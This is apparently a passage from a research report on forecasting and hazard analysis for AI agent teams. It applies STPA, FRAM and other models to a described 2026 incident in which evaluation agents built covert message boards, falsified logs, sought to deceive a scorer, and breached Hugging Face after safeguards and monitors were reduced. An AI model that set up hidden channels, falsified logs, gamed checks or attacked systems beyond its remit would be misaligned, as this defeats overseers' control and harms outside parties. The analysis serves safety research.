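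Suppose the engineer has two hours a day for approvals. With 10 requests a day, each gets 12 minutes. As the company runs more teams, the number rises to 24 and each gets 5 minutes. The coder's explanations are clear and usually right, so the engineer and the reviewer rely on them more. The coder also writes many of the new tests, which tend to miss the same faults it does. Over six months, the share of faults that get past the tests rises from 10 to 20 percent, past the reviewer from 25 to 40 percent, and past the engineer from 10 to 30 percent. The chance of a faulty merge is now 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.0048, nearly ten times the original figure, although nobody has broken a rule or missed a deadline. FRAM's term for this kind of combined effect is resonance.

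An analyst using STPA could find parts of this. The table already includes "The engineer approves a faulty change", which the analyst could explain by too much trust in the coder. But STPA examines one command at a time, and each of the three changes might look tolerable in its own row. FRAM focuses on what connects the changes, here the growing volume of work and the explanation that both checkers read.

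The two methods come from rival schools. Hollnagel contrasts his approach with a conventional one he calls Safety-I. Leveson (2020) replies in *Safety III* that his description of conventional practice bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. This dispute about the profession's history does not settle which method finds more hazards.

### Applications to frontier AI

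Researchers have begun to apply these methods to AI companies that use their own agents internally. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) started from a published sketch of a safety case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) for a research agent with access to sensitive code. Several of the causes of hazards Mylius found were organizational. Staff who noticed a problem might delay a shutdown under commercial pressure, or lack the authority to insist on one. In another scenario, nothing confirmed that a command had taken effect. The sketch was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius does not claim that only STPA could have found these causes.

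*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) sorts possible causes by the part of the control loop in which they arise. Safety constraints may be missing because no one feels responsible for setting them. An AI system may act so much faster than its human supervisors that they have to predict its behavior instead of responding to feedback. This is a more severe form of the lag that can destabilize a single loop. An organization may relax its controls after a period without accidents, even if it was only lucky. To catch this erosion, Barrett and colleagues recommend regular audits and a formal check whenever the system changes. They leave out interactions among several AI agents, so their list would cover the engineer's supervision of one coder better than the whole bug-repair team.

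Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, applied three methods to one scenario, a coding agent at a generic AI company that they reconstructed from public documents. The methods were STPA, FRAM and Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA). In STECA, analysts read a description of how a system should operate and look for missing controllers, responsibilities and feedback.

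STECA showed that the public documents described four important tasks without naming anyone to carry them out. These included pausing the use of a model and reporting incidents to regulators. The documents named a role with the power to expand a model's deployment, but none with the power to reduce it. The companies may well have assigned these tasks internally without saying so publicly.

Using STPA, Carlucci and colleagues found that an order to stop an agent could come too late, either because the decision procedure took too long or because a warning was slow to reach the person in charge. Using FRAM, they found a delay much like the late approval in the bug-repair example. Automated monitoring ran after an agent's session had ended, so its risk score could arrive after the code was merged.

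FRAM also produced four patterns of erosion. The rules behind several safeguards may loosen together because they are all under the same pressure to save time. A new model may come into use before anyone has adjusted the safeguards to it. The agent's code gradually becomes the standard by which people and programs judge its later code. Finally, reviewers who read the agent's explanation along with its code tend to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code independently, even when they have plenty of time.

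These patterns are hypotheses, because FRAM is meant for observed work and Carlucci and colleagues had only descriptions of how the work should go. They discarded two other patterns, one because it was unrealistic given the safeguards they had assumed and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance.

### Dependence on the analyst

Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that other analysts could reach different control structures and hazards from the same documents. Writing down the steps does not prevent such disagreement, but it lets a critic see where a judgment entered the analysis. The team also had a language model draft about 250 loss scenarios and a second instance of the model group these into a few dozen types, which may have influenced what the team considered.

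A company can estimate how much an analysis has missed by having two teams do it separately. Suppose one team finds 30 scenarios, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all scenarios, there are 24 ÷ 0.6 = 40 in total, of which the teams together found 36. The true total is probably higher, because people with similar training tend to overlook the same things.

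Evidence that STPA finds more than older methods is thin. The 2018 handbook reports that STPA did better in every comparison, but by 2026 Leveson wrote that there had been very few scientific comparisons. The best one Leveson cites is of a fertilizer plant that had had a hydrogen fire. One expert team used STPA and another used HAZOP, an established method that looks for deviations from intended operation. Neither team knew about the fire. The HAZOP team recommended 436 actions but missed a requirement for a valve that contributed to the fire. The STPA team identified the causes with less than half the people and time. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single plant.

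### No probabilities

Neither method estimates how often a hazard will occur. STPA is deliberately a worst-case method, and Carlucci and colleagues declined even to rank their findings because the public record has no data on frequency. A forecaster can still use the analysis to decide what to measure. For example, the row on late approvals is a reason to count the changes that the engineer rejects after the merge.

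Calculating that number from the average delay would be a mistake, because suspicious changes take longer to read. Suppose the engineer rejects 10 of 200 changes, and 12 percent of all decisions are late. At that rate, about one rejection would come after the merge. But perhaps six of the ten rejections are late, in which case the time limit would let through most of the changes the engineer was there to stop.

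### Agents that reason about their supervisors

STPA can include an agent that ignores commands because a control structure "does not assume obedience" (Leveson and Thomas). Leveson adds that analysts can use STPA to study deliberate as well as accidental causes of loss. FRAM's users, by contrast, assume that people and machines are doing their best under imperfect conditions, so Carlucci and colleagues warn that it does not cover an agent that adapts its behavior to escape monitoring. They also had to set aside FRAM's usual assumption that technology varies little.

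Both methods have more difficulty with an agent whose behavior depends on what it expects its supervisors to do. In the control structure, the engineer's decision affects the coder only once the engineer has made it. But a coder that has read the approval rules may work differently because of them. Suppose 20 percent of its changes are faulty when its prompt mentions an approval before the merge, and 26 percent when the prompt mentions one afterwards. Moving the approval after the merge would then raise the number of faults by 30 percent and delay their discovery, but the arrows in the diagram would stay the same.

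Barrett and colleagues allow for an AI system with its own model of its controller. For the bug-repair team, the analysts could add the coder's beliefs about the engineer to the diagram and repeat the analysis whenever they change a safeguard. This would remind them that the coder may respond to the change, but they could not use it to predict how.

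## One incident examined with each framework

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents run by OpenAI attacked the computer systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills and had meant each one to work alone. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives OpenAI's account, and a longer technical report from OpenAI adds a detailed timeline. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated independently. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They relied on AI agents to read most of this material and warn that some errors probably remain.

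### The test and the attack

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the tasks, and some of these are probably impossible.

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them with "reduced cyber refusals" and without the filters that block hacking in its products, as OpenAI (2026) explained on July 21. It also left off the monitors it uses in many other runs to read agents' reasoning, though ordinary security alerts still worked. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model.

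| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in a shared service that supplies software packages |
| Late May | Agents reach the internet through the service; an internal team notices this and the messages |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to an evaluation whose agents use the service as a message board; on-call staff advise that it need not stop |
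| July 4–7 | Heavy use by agents knocks out the service; OpenAI rebuilds it, which erases the board, and resumes the evaluations |
| July 8 | Agents set up a new board by a different method |
| July 10–11 | Agents find Hugging Face credentials and begin the attack |
| July 12 | Many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stop running for unknown reasons |
| July 13 | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |
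| July 19–20 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents' activity, which it then connects to Hugging Face |

The agents used exposed credentials and previously unknown software flaws to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and copy some private data.

About 1,200 agents used the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Over 90 percent of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack joined in. OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, so most never found the board.

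Within hours of setting it up, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without breaking into anything. They could have passed by submitting these flags, but they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed a scorer would check whether they had used the specified flaw. OpenAI's version had no such scorer, yet the agents spent days looking for ways to deceive it and hoped to find clues about it at Hugging Face.

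OpenAI at first described the motive as stealing test solutions. Wijk and colleagues used an AI agent to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified the main motive as learning about the scorer for about 60 of them and as finding solutions or other agents' transcripts for about 30. The investigators did not have time to check the classification carefully.

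### What an analyst could have predicted

To compare the frameworks fairly, we use only what people could have known by July 7, when OpenAI resumed the evaluations. An outsider could have read *ExploitGym* (2026), which reported that the best agent solved 157 tasks within two hours. Someone inside OpenAI could also have known about the messages in May, the alert in June, the outage and the research model's training. But different people knew different parts of this, and the leaders who handled the July outage did not know that the board existed. The second column of the table assumes an analyst who knew all of these facts.

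| Framework | Could have predicted on July 7 | Explains only afterwards | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility model | Agents with unsolved tasks will seek more access and information | Why agents with correct flags kept going | How many will join, and who will risk their own task |
| Feedback control | Agents will find another channel, and OpenAI will take about a week to notice | Why no agent could tell that it had already succeeded | What agents will do with the channel |
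| Step models | Longer runs will break the rules more often | How mostly failed actions led to a breach | The effect of sharing discoveries |
| Organizational theory | OpenAI will repair the service and carry on | How the agents divided their work | Whether agents meant to be separate will organize at all |
| Complex systems | One agent's discovery can reach many others | The jump in participation on July 11 | Whether agents copied one another or reacted alike |
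| STPA | Nobody may stop a dangerous run in time | Which warnings failed to reach which people | How likely an attack is |

The most precise of these predictions concern OpenAI's staff. Agents gained administrator access to the package service on June 26, and responders discovered this nine days later, on July 5. If detection had not improved, a second breach would probably also last a week or more. The second breach lasted 11 days, from July 8 to July 19. One earlier case is weak evidence for a forecast, but this forecast was specific enough to be proved wrong. The delay was also far too long to protect anyone, because the agents needed only about 30 hours after obtaining their first working credentials to start running commands on Hugging Face's servers.

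Feedback control also gives a reason to expect a new channel, because correcting an error without removing its cause is likely to lead to another error. OpenAI's repair blocked the known routes and happened to erase the messages, but the unsolved tasks, the persistent model and the shared service all remained. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that agents rebuilt the board two days later "through a completely different mechanism".

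An STPA analyst would have examined the command to stop an evaluation. Staff did not give that command on June 27. The pause that OpenAI ended on July 7 was too short, because the leaders responsible did not yet understand what the agents had been doing. The eventual stop came too late, nearly a week after Hugging Face had locked the agents out. Mylius's 2025 analysis of a different system had already listed staff who delay a shutdown, so this is not only hindsight. But the control structure would also have needed an arrow between agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated. An analyst working from the design documents would have left that arrow out, although the May 12 note would have given anyone who knew about it a reason to draw it.

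Allison's organizational model leads to the same conclusion, because it predicts that an organization will repeat its routines. OpenAI treated the July outage as a service fault, repaired it and resumed work. Allison's model is less useful for predicting what the agents did. Once they had a board, they had to divide work and share information as any organization does, and they developed conventions for claiming a task, asking others to wait and vetoing a plan. But the theory doesn't predict that agents without an official way to communicate will create their own. A better reason to expect this was that OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate.

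The expected-utility model correctly predicts the general direction of the agents' behavior. They sought internet access, credentials and administrator rights, as instrumental convergence predicts for almost any goal. The model can also explain why agents with correct flags did not submit them. Submitting ended the run, while waiting kept that option open and might reveal a way past the scorer. For an agent that cares only about passing, waiting is at least as good as submitting, provided nothing cuts the run short. But many agents probably lost their chance to submit when they stopped running on July 12.

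This explanation depends on the false belief about the scorer. An agent with the same goal and a correct belief would have submitted its flag and finished. Even someone who knew the agents' goal exactly on July 7 would have predicted the wrong behavior unless they also guessed what the agents would read and how the agents would interpret it. Feedback control instead explains the behavior by the lack of a score before the end of a run, which left even an agent with a correct flag without a signal that its error was zero.

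Step models predict that long runs are riskier, and OpenAI found that agents given more reasoning effort were more likely to join the board. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the same risk in earlier internal use of a model trained for long tasks, which had more opportunities to take unwanted actions because it was persistent.

The usual step model would have badly underestimated the chance of a breach. Fortune (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that most of the agents' 17,600 actions failed. Suppose an attack needs five steps and each attempt at a step works with probability 0.1 (illustrative). An agent with one attempt per step succeeds once in 100,000 runs, and if 1,000 such agents work separately, the chance that any of them succeeds is only 1 percent. If the agents share every success, each can start from the last step that any of them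 passed. Twenty attempts at a step then give an 88 percent chance of passing it (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the chance of passing all five steps is 52 percent. The whole attack takes at most 100 attempts. This calculation assumes that attempts fail independently, which probably overstates the benefit of retrying when the agents are copies of one model. Still, it shows how much the chance of a breach depends on whether the agents can communicate.

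### Did the group act like one goal-seeker?

Hugging Face's first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent system". Hundreds of agents looked like one attacker from outside, much as Allison's chess game looks like the work of one player.

The transcripts partly support this view. Agents specialized, followed assignments and gave away discoveries that did not help with their own tasks. One coordinator sent about 10 percent of all assignments while it was active. To get results that would help others, some agents ran experiments that would probably end their own runs. Recruiters looked for volunteers who had little budget left, as a single planner would to economize. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that no agent of similar ability could have reached alone.

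Most of the agents' cooperation can be explained without a group goal, however. Agents with impossible tasks all wanted a general way past the scorer, so each could pursue its own success and still contribute to the same project. Only the self-sacrifice is hard to explain this way. An agent with a very large remaining budget agreed to end its run for an experiment after others pressed it to, reasoning that its own utility was perhaps "already near zero". Yet the agent that had first proposed such experiments removed its own experiment at the last minute because it did not want to risk its task. A single utility function for the group could fit both decisions if the two agents had different chances of passing. But nobody has measured those chances, and if we can assume whatever chances we like, the function could fit almost any decision.

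The coordination was also often poor. One agent announced a risky plan and allowed about 40 seconds for objections. OpenAI quotes another complaining that a group had ignored its requests to pause and was blocking its work. A few agents refused to take part in the attack, and the coordinator that sent so many assignments seems to have lost interest when Hugging Face turned out to be unrelated to its task. Treating the group as one goal-seeker would have helped Hugging Face guess what the attackers would look for next, but it would have been a poor guide to what any particular agent would do or what would happen if the agents' tasks changed.

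### Did agents with situational goals copy one another?

William Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, offers a different reading in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Anderson distinguishes agents that pursue a bad goal in every setting from agents whose bad goals depend on their situation. The second case is called context-dependent misalignment. An agent might work honestly on most tasks but cheat when it cannot finish one. If many copies are in the same situation, they may all start cheating at about the same time, without any long-term plan.

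There is good evidence that the situation affected the agents' behavior. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other ((0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700)). After the incident, OpenAI found that agents' tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when OpenAI used the scaffold and instructions from its public products. Because this was an experiment, it is stronger evidence than the pattern on the board. A forecaster who had tested the research model only under product conditions would have seen very little of the behavior.

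The evidence for copying is weaker, though some agents did cite their peers. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another stopped because the attack was unauthorized, then resumed when a different agent posted permission with a six-minute deadline. On July 11, participation rose from about 20 percent of the agents on the board to over 90 percent after one of them showed that it could read files on a Hugging Face server.

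A jump like this could come from copying or from similar agents reacting to the same useful news. Log falsification is a clearer case of copying. At least three agents seem to have separately found a technique for falsifying their own logs, without others taking it up. Another agent posted an easy-to-use version on July 9, and by the end of that day at least 30 agents had falsified part of their logs.

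Other habits arose independently more than once. The agent that founded the main board did not know that other agents had started a board hours earlier. Two agents separately invented personal mailboxes. OpenAI also found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training after using improvised channels, which probably reinforced the habit. Many agents may therefore have started with the same tendency, which would make the incident partly a correlated failure.

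Anderson wrote while the investigations were still under way and is careful about how little is known. The agents would probably not have found the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually easy to influence. The missing monitors, the reduced refusals and uncertainty about how much alignment training the models had received make it even harder to generalize. The later reports do not remove this problem. The figure of over 90 percent describes agents that had already found the board and stayed on it for hours, so it does not estimate the chance that an ordinary agent would join an attack.

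Wijk and colleagues could not rerun the research model without the board to distinguish between the two explanations, because OpenAI had cut off access to the model after the incident. Vaid later found strong copying in controlled experiments, but with other models and a different kind of cheating. So far, the evidence that the agents' goals depended on their situation is stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how far those goals spread.

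### The danger of hindsight

Suppose the agents had never left the package service. An analyst could have said that they placed a high value on obeying the law, that OpenAI's repair had stabilized the loop, or that the attack needed too many steps. The analyst could also have said that the agents failed to organize, that each cheat led, on average, to fewer than one more, or that the safety constraints held. All six frameworks can explain this outcome as easily as the real one, so they predicted neither, and their explanations of the real one are weak evidence in their favor.

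One of the investigators, who were the people closest to the evidence, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence about being surprised by the attack. Hindsight can also affect claims about safeguards. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had by then used what it learned from the incident to improve its detection of this kind of behavior, so the estimate does not show how well the monitors available in early July would have done.

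On July 7, an analyst could have predicted that agents would open another unauthorized channel within two weeks and that OpenAI would need more than three days to stop them. Either prediction could have been wrong. Predicting that agents would attack Hugging Face would have been more impressive. One clue was that in May, agents looking for missing files had used exposed Hugging Face credentials. That clue stands out now because we know which company the agents attacked. An analyst reading the logs at the time would have had to pick out Hugging Face from all the other sites the agents had tried to reach.

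## Choosing a model and scoring its predictions

Few decisions require all six of the frameworks applied to the Hugging Face incident. Suppose the company with the bug-repair team is considering no longer requiring the engineer's approval for changes to code that handles customers' records. The company can use four questions to choose how to forecast the result.

1. What decision depends on the forecast? The company needs to know whether faulty releases would become too common, which takes less precision than predicting their exact number. Sometimes a ranking is enough, as with the team structures that Kim and colleagues' model picked correctly in 87 percent of held-out cases.
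2. What is the unit? It could be one loop, one run, a team, a population of teams, or a deployment with its people and procedures. The approval is part of the deployment, so testing the coder alone would not be enough.
3. What data are available? The company has records of 200 approval decisions, 10 of them rejections. That is enough for a rough rate of ordinary faults, but not for the rate at which changes delete records.
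4. Does the decision need a frequency, a mechanism or a worst case? A frequency will do for budgeting the cost of ordinary faults. Preventing them requires a mechanism, and the company needs a worst case for deleted records because even one such loss may be unacceptable.

The company should therefore start with hazard analysis to find the ways records could be lost, and use a step model for the ordinary faults.

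| Framework | What it needs | What it produces | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected-utility model | Repeated choices between known outcomes | The option the agent will choose | Fitted utilities predict new choices no better than a simple rule |
| Feedback control | Results before and after each correction | Whether errors shrink, grow or oscillate | More rounds of correction miss the predicted limit |
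| Step models | Records of many complete runs | The success rate for a given length or design | New runs miss the forecast, or the chain fails its fit tests |
| Organizational theory | Who divides, sees, rejects and joins the work | Where the team will fail and what would help | Showing the reviewer the bug report does not reduce misread reports |
| Complex systems | Who reads whose work, and how often readers copy it | Whether a behavior spreads | Planted cheats keep spreading when $R$ is below 1 |
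| STPA and FRAM | A control diagram or a description of daily work | Ways a loss could occur, without probabilities | A loss occurs in a way that is not on the list |

A failed test is evidence against the model of one system, but the same framework may still work for another. With STPA, the failure may also be due to the analysts, since two teams can draw up different lists.

### The CASE framework

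*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) chooses a discipline by scale alone. It assigns control theory to single agents, complex adaptive systems theory to groups of agents, and cybernetics to teams of people and agents. For whole fleets, it uses site reliability engineering, the discipline of keeping large online services running. This is a reasonable answer to the question about the unit, but it leaves out the other three questions. For example, a forecaster who wants one agent's success rate on four-hour tasks needs a step model, even though the framework assigns control theory to single agents.

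Telukunta and colleagues collected 62 documented failures of deployed agents from public databases, company reports and researchers' disclosures. They found that 51 of them (82 percent) involved more than one of the four layers.

Claude Opus 4.8 extracted features from each case twice, using differently worded prompts. Fixed rules then assigned layers based on those features, and the first author settled disagreements. The main layer was the earliest one whose controls could have stopped the failure, which put 52 of the 62 cases in the single-agent layer. Any other layer that contributed to the failure was recorded as a secondary code, and the 82 percent is the share of cases with at least one.

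A second language model, from OpenAI, agreed fairly well with Claude on which cases to include and on each case's main layer, but the secondary layers they chose overlapped by only 17 percent on average. Two coders can agree that a failure crossed layers but disagree about which ones, so the 82 percent figure may be more reliable than the detailed pattern of connections between layers.

The choice of categories also limits the result. The fleet layer includes missing monitoring, and any failure that became public had got past whatever monitoring there was. Coders can therefore often add the fleet layer as a secondary code, as they did in 43 of the 52 single-agent cases. If the categories had treated monitoring as part of the agent's own loop, as control theory treats a sensor, some of these cases might have stayed within one layer.

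Telukunta and colleagues report two failed predictions. They expected many failures to be mainly at the layer of agent groups or human oversight, but only 15 percent were. They also expected oversight to be the weakest layer in companies' deployments, but the group layer was weakest or tied for weakest in all 35 they scored. The first result is hard to interpret because the coding rule makes the single-agent layer a more likely classification. None of their studies tested whether the discipline assigned to a scale predicts failures at that scale better than another discipline would.

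### Passing numbers from one model to another

If failures do cross scales, a forecaster may need several models, with one supplying numbers or categories to the next. For example, organizational theory suggests that the planner will miss the second cause of some bugs. The company could then fit one step model to bugs with a single cause and another to bugs with several. Suppose the team fixes 70 percent of the first kind and 40 percent of the second. If 80 percent of bugs have a single cause, the overall forecast is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 64 percent. If only 50 percent do, the forecast drops to 55 percent, even though the team is no worse at fixing either kind.

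Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, combined tests of single agents with a model of how a system fails. Three language models read official web pages about chemicals and listed the hazard warnings, and the system kept each warning that a majority reported. The system's chance of failure is

$$\theta = v + (1-v)\,\Phi,$$

where $v$ is the chance that the voting software fails and $\Phi$ is the chance that at least two of the language models do. However many language models vote, the system fails at least as often as the voting software.

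Tunctürk and colleagues predicted from the separate tests that the system would fail on 3.6 to 6.2 percent of requests. The best language model alone had an estimated failure rate of 0.05 to 3.6 percent, so voting protected against the weakest model but was not clearly better than the best one. The system failed once in 90 votes. A server error had removed one model's answer, so the rule required the other two to agree, and one of them had omitted a warning. The calculation did not include this situation, but a hazard analysis of the voting rule might have found it.

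### When failures are correlated

The usual shortcut for combining the agents' separate probabilities is to multiply them, which assumes that the agents fail independently. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested this assumption in *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* on 6,000 tasks in which one agent passed its work to another running on the same language model. The first agent failed on 39.4 percent of tasks and the second on 37.2 percent.

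| Result | Multiplying the separate rates | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Both agents fail | 14.6% | 36.3% |
| Both agents succeed | 38.1% | 59.7% |

Multiplying probabilities underestimated the success rate of a chain, in which both agents must succeed, and overestimated the success rate of a backup, in which one success is enough. The overestimate is the dangerous error for a company that relies on a reviewer to catch the coder's faults.

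Some of the second agent's failures may have come from the faulty work it received. But pairs that never saw each other's work also tended to fail together. Using a language model from another company for one agent weakened this tendency, yet both agents still failed on 33 percent of tasks, compared with the 14 percent expected if their failures were independent. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) points out that different language models may also fail together because they rely on the same faulty evidence or tools.

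Retries raise the same problem. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 software repairs. One agent solved 34.4 percent on an average attempt. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, the agent would solve 88 percent of the tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5 percent all five times. The actual figures were 52.9 and 15.5 percent, because the tasks, like METR's, varied in difficulty.

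The best remedy is to run the agents on the same tasks and count how often both fail. Their separate failure rates of 39.4 and 37.2 percent imply only that both fail on between 0 and 37.2 percent of tasks.

Fitting a standard statistical model of the correlation can be worse than admitting this uncertainty. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three agents whose failures matched such a model in every pair but not in all three together. They used the fitted model to calculate a lower limit on the chance that all three succeed. The limit should have been below the true value 95 percent of the time, but it was below it in 36 percent of simulations with 250 tasks and 1 percent with 2,000, because more data narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong value.

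### Scoring forecasts with the Brier score

Suppose that before the team's next ten jobs, a step model gives each an 80 percent chance of success, while an organizational model gives each 60 percent because it allows for bad plans. Six jobs succeed (illustrative). For such forecasts, the Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so a lower score is better:

$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(q_i-x_i)^2,$$

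where $q_i$ is the forecast for job $i$, and $x_i$ is 1 if the job succeeds and 0 if it fails. The scores are

- step model: (6 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) ÷ 10 = 0.28
- organizational model: (6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6²) ÷ 10 = 0.24.

Someone who gave every job a 50 percent chance would have scored 0.25, better than the step model.

MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, explains how to split the score into three parts. The first is the uncertainty in the outcomes, here 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which no forecaster can change. The second is a penalty for forecasts that are too high or too low, which is (0.8 − 0.6)² = 0.04 for the step model and zero for the organizational model. The third is a reduction for forecasts that separate likely successes from likely failures. Neither model gets this reduction because each gives every job the same chance. Suppose a third model gave five jobs 80 percent and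 the other five 40 percent, and four of the first five and two of the others succeeded. Its average forecast would match the organizational model's, but it would score 0.20 instead of 0.24.

A score can be interpreted only in relation to the set of jobs it comes from. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that even perfect probabilities can get a Brier score close to 0.25 when about half the outcomes are successes. Forecasters should therefore predict the same jobs, and they should record their forecasts before the jobs start. MacKay also advises against giving a prize only to the top scorer, because it gives those who are behind a reason to exaggerate.

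### Why ten jobs settle little

The organizational model may have won by luck. If every job had a true chance of 80 percent, the organizational model would still beat the step model in 12 percent of sets of ten jobs and tie in 20 percent. If the true chance were 60 percent, the step model would win in 17 percent of sets and tie in 21 percent.

Each failed job adds 0.28 to the step model's disadvantage, and each success takes away 0.12. If 60 percent of jobs succeed in the long run, the disadvantage averages 0.04 per job with a standard deviation of 0.196. Over ten jobs, the average has a standard deviation of 0.196 ÷ √10 = 0.062, which is larger than the gap itself. If one of two constant forecasts is correct and equals $p$, and the other differs from it by $\delta$, the expected gap reaches two standard deviations after about

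$$N = \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

jobs. That is 96 jobs here, after which the better model should win about 97 percent of the time. Telling 60 percent from 70 would take about 384.

The jobs used to score predictions have to be different from one another. Tunctürk and colleagues had 267 usable test runs but only nine chemicals, and one language model's failures all came from a single chemical. Similarly, running an agent on ten bugs ten times each would provide much less evidence than running it on 100 different bugs.

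Rare events require far more data. The company would need about 32,000 jobs to tell whether the team deletes records in one job per 1,000 or in two per 1,000, if the higher rate is correct. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends checking, before any data arrive, whether the expected number of observations could separate the forecasts. For deletions, that number will usually be too small, which is another reason to use a worst-case method.

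### What invalidates a fitted model

A predictive model that scores best over 100 jobs can be trusted only for the system that did those jobs. Several studies show that forecasts quickly get worse when the system changes. In *Agent Psychometrics*, Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026) estimate one ability for each language model and another for each scaffold. They add the two, subtract the task's difficulty and convert the result into a probability of success. The method can predict how a new pairing will perform, but only if both the language model and the scaffold appear in earlier data.

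Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, tested a similar method on two public coding benchmarks. Its forecasts of an agent's success rate missed by 4 to 7 percentage points on average when earlier data included both the language model and the scaffold. The error was about 11 points when one was new and 12 to 20 when both were. Even when an earlier agent had the same language model and scaffold by name, the 95 percent intervals contained the new agent's measured ability only 58 percent of the time. Bulut suggests that unrecorded changes, such as new scaffold versions or extra attempts, caused part of the difference.

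Researchers disagree about whether the language model or the scaffold matters more. Where the benchmark data allowed a fair comparison, Bulut attributed 81 to 91 percent of the variation in ability to the language model and 5 to 14 percent to the scaffold. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with three language models and three scaffolds, changing the scaffold moved success rates by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the language model moved them by only 2.5 to 5. But they had chosen language models of nearly equal ability and scaffolds that ranged from minimal to elaborate, whereas Bulut's data included weak and strong language models. The company should therefore measure the effect of the particular change it plans to make.

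Changing the team structure can matter just as much. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that introduced faults into agents' messages. Teams of equals completed 53 percent of tasks, while teams arranged in a sequence or hierarchy completed about 3 percent.

When the reward changes, a measurement can stop tracking what it stands for. If the company starts training the coder to win the reviewer's approval, approvals may rise even though the coder fixes no more bugs than before, and a model fitted to the old approvals would make wrong predictions.

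| Change | What may no longer hold | Check to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Almost every measured rate | Success on a fixed set of jobs, how often revision spoils correct code, and copying of a planted cheat |
| Scaffold or prompt | Memory and recovery from errors | What compaction removes, and the share of errors repaired within 1, 3, 5 and 10 steps |
| Tool | The list of possible actions | The hazard analysis, starting with the new commands |
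| Reward or visible tests | The link between passing and a real repair | Success on tests the coder cannot see |
| Team structure | Where errors enter and who can stop them | How often the coder and reviewer fail on the same job |
| Mix of bugs | The average success rate | The share of each kind of bug |

These checks can be done with few tasks. Bulut estimated agents' success rates on 500 tasks from 25, choosing each task to match the current estimate of the agent's ability. The average error was 3.2 points, compared with 7.0 when the success rate on 25 random tasks was used as the estimate.

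A different result after a change may be due to chance rather than a model that needs refitting. Bjarnason and colleagues found that the success rates of identical agents varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points across ten repetitions of the 500 tasks. If the step model predicts 65.5 percent success on 200 new jobs, chance alone could easily produce anything from 59 to 72 percent. The company should decide in advance how large a difference would justify refitting.

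## Does giving up the utility model make agents safer?

If the company switches from a utility model of the bug-repair team to a step model, the team will behave exactly as before. The new description can affect safety only by changing what people do, for example if the company removes a safeguard because of it. Building an agent that is not a utility maximizer is a different proposal, because it may change what the agent does. People often confuse the two, and can then mistake evidence that the expected-utility model predicts badly for evidence that agents are safe.

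### Bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could become very capable and general as a collection of services rather than as one agent with its own goals. Each service does a limited task with limited time and resources, such as translating a document or designing a circuit. Some services develop new services, so the collection can take on almost any task. No part of it needs a long-term goal that a shutdown would interfere with.

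The bug-repair team is already close to this design. The company could bring it closer by erasing the shared notes after each job and giving the coder only the files listed in the plan. Such limits restrict what a call can do regardless of the language model's preferences, but someone has to enforce them, as the shared message board in the Hugging Face incident showed. A scaffold also joins many short calls into one long run, which restores some of the persistence the limits were meant to remove.

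### Agents with no preference about shutdown

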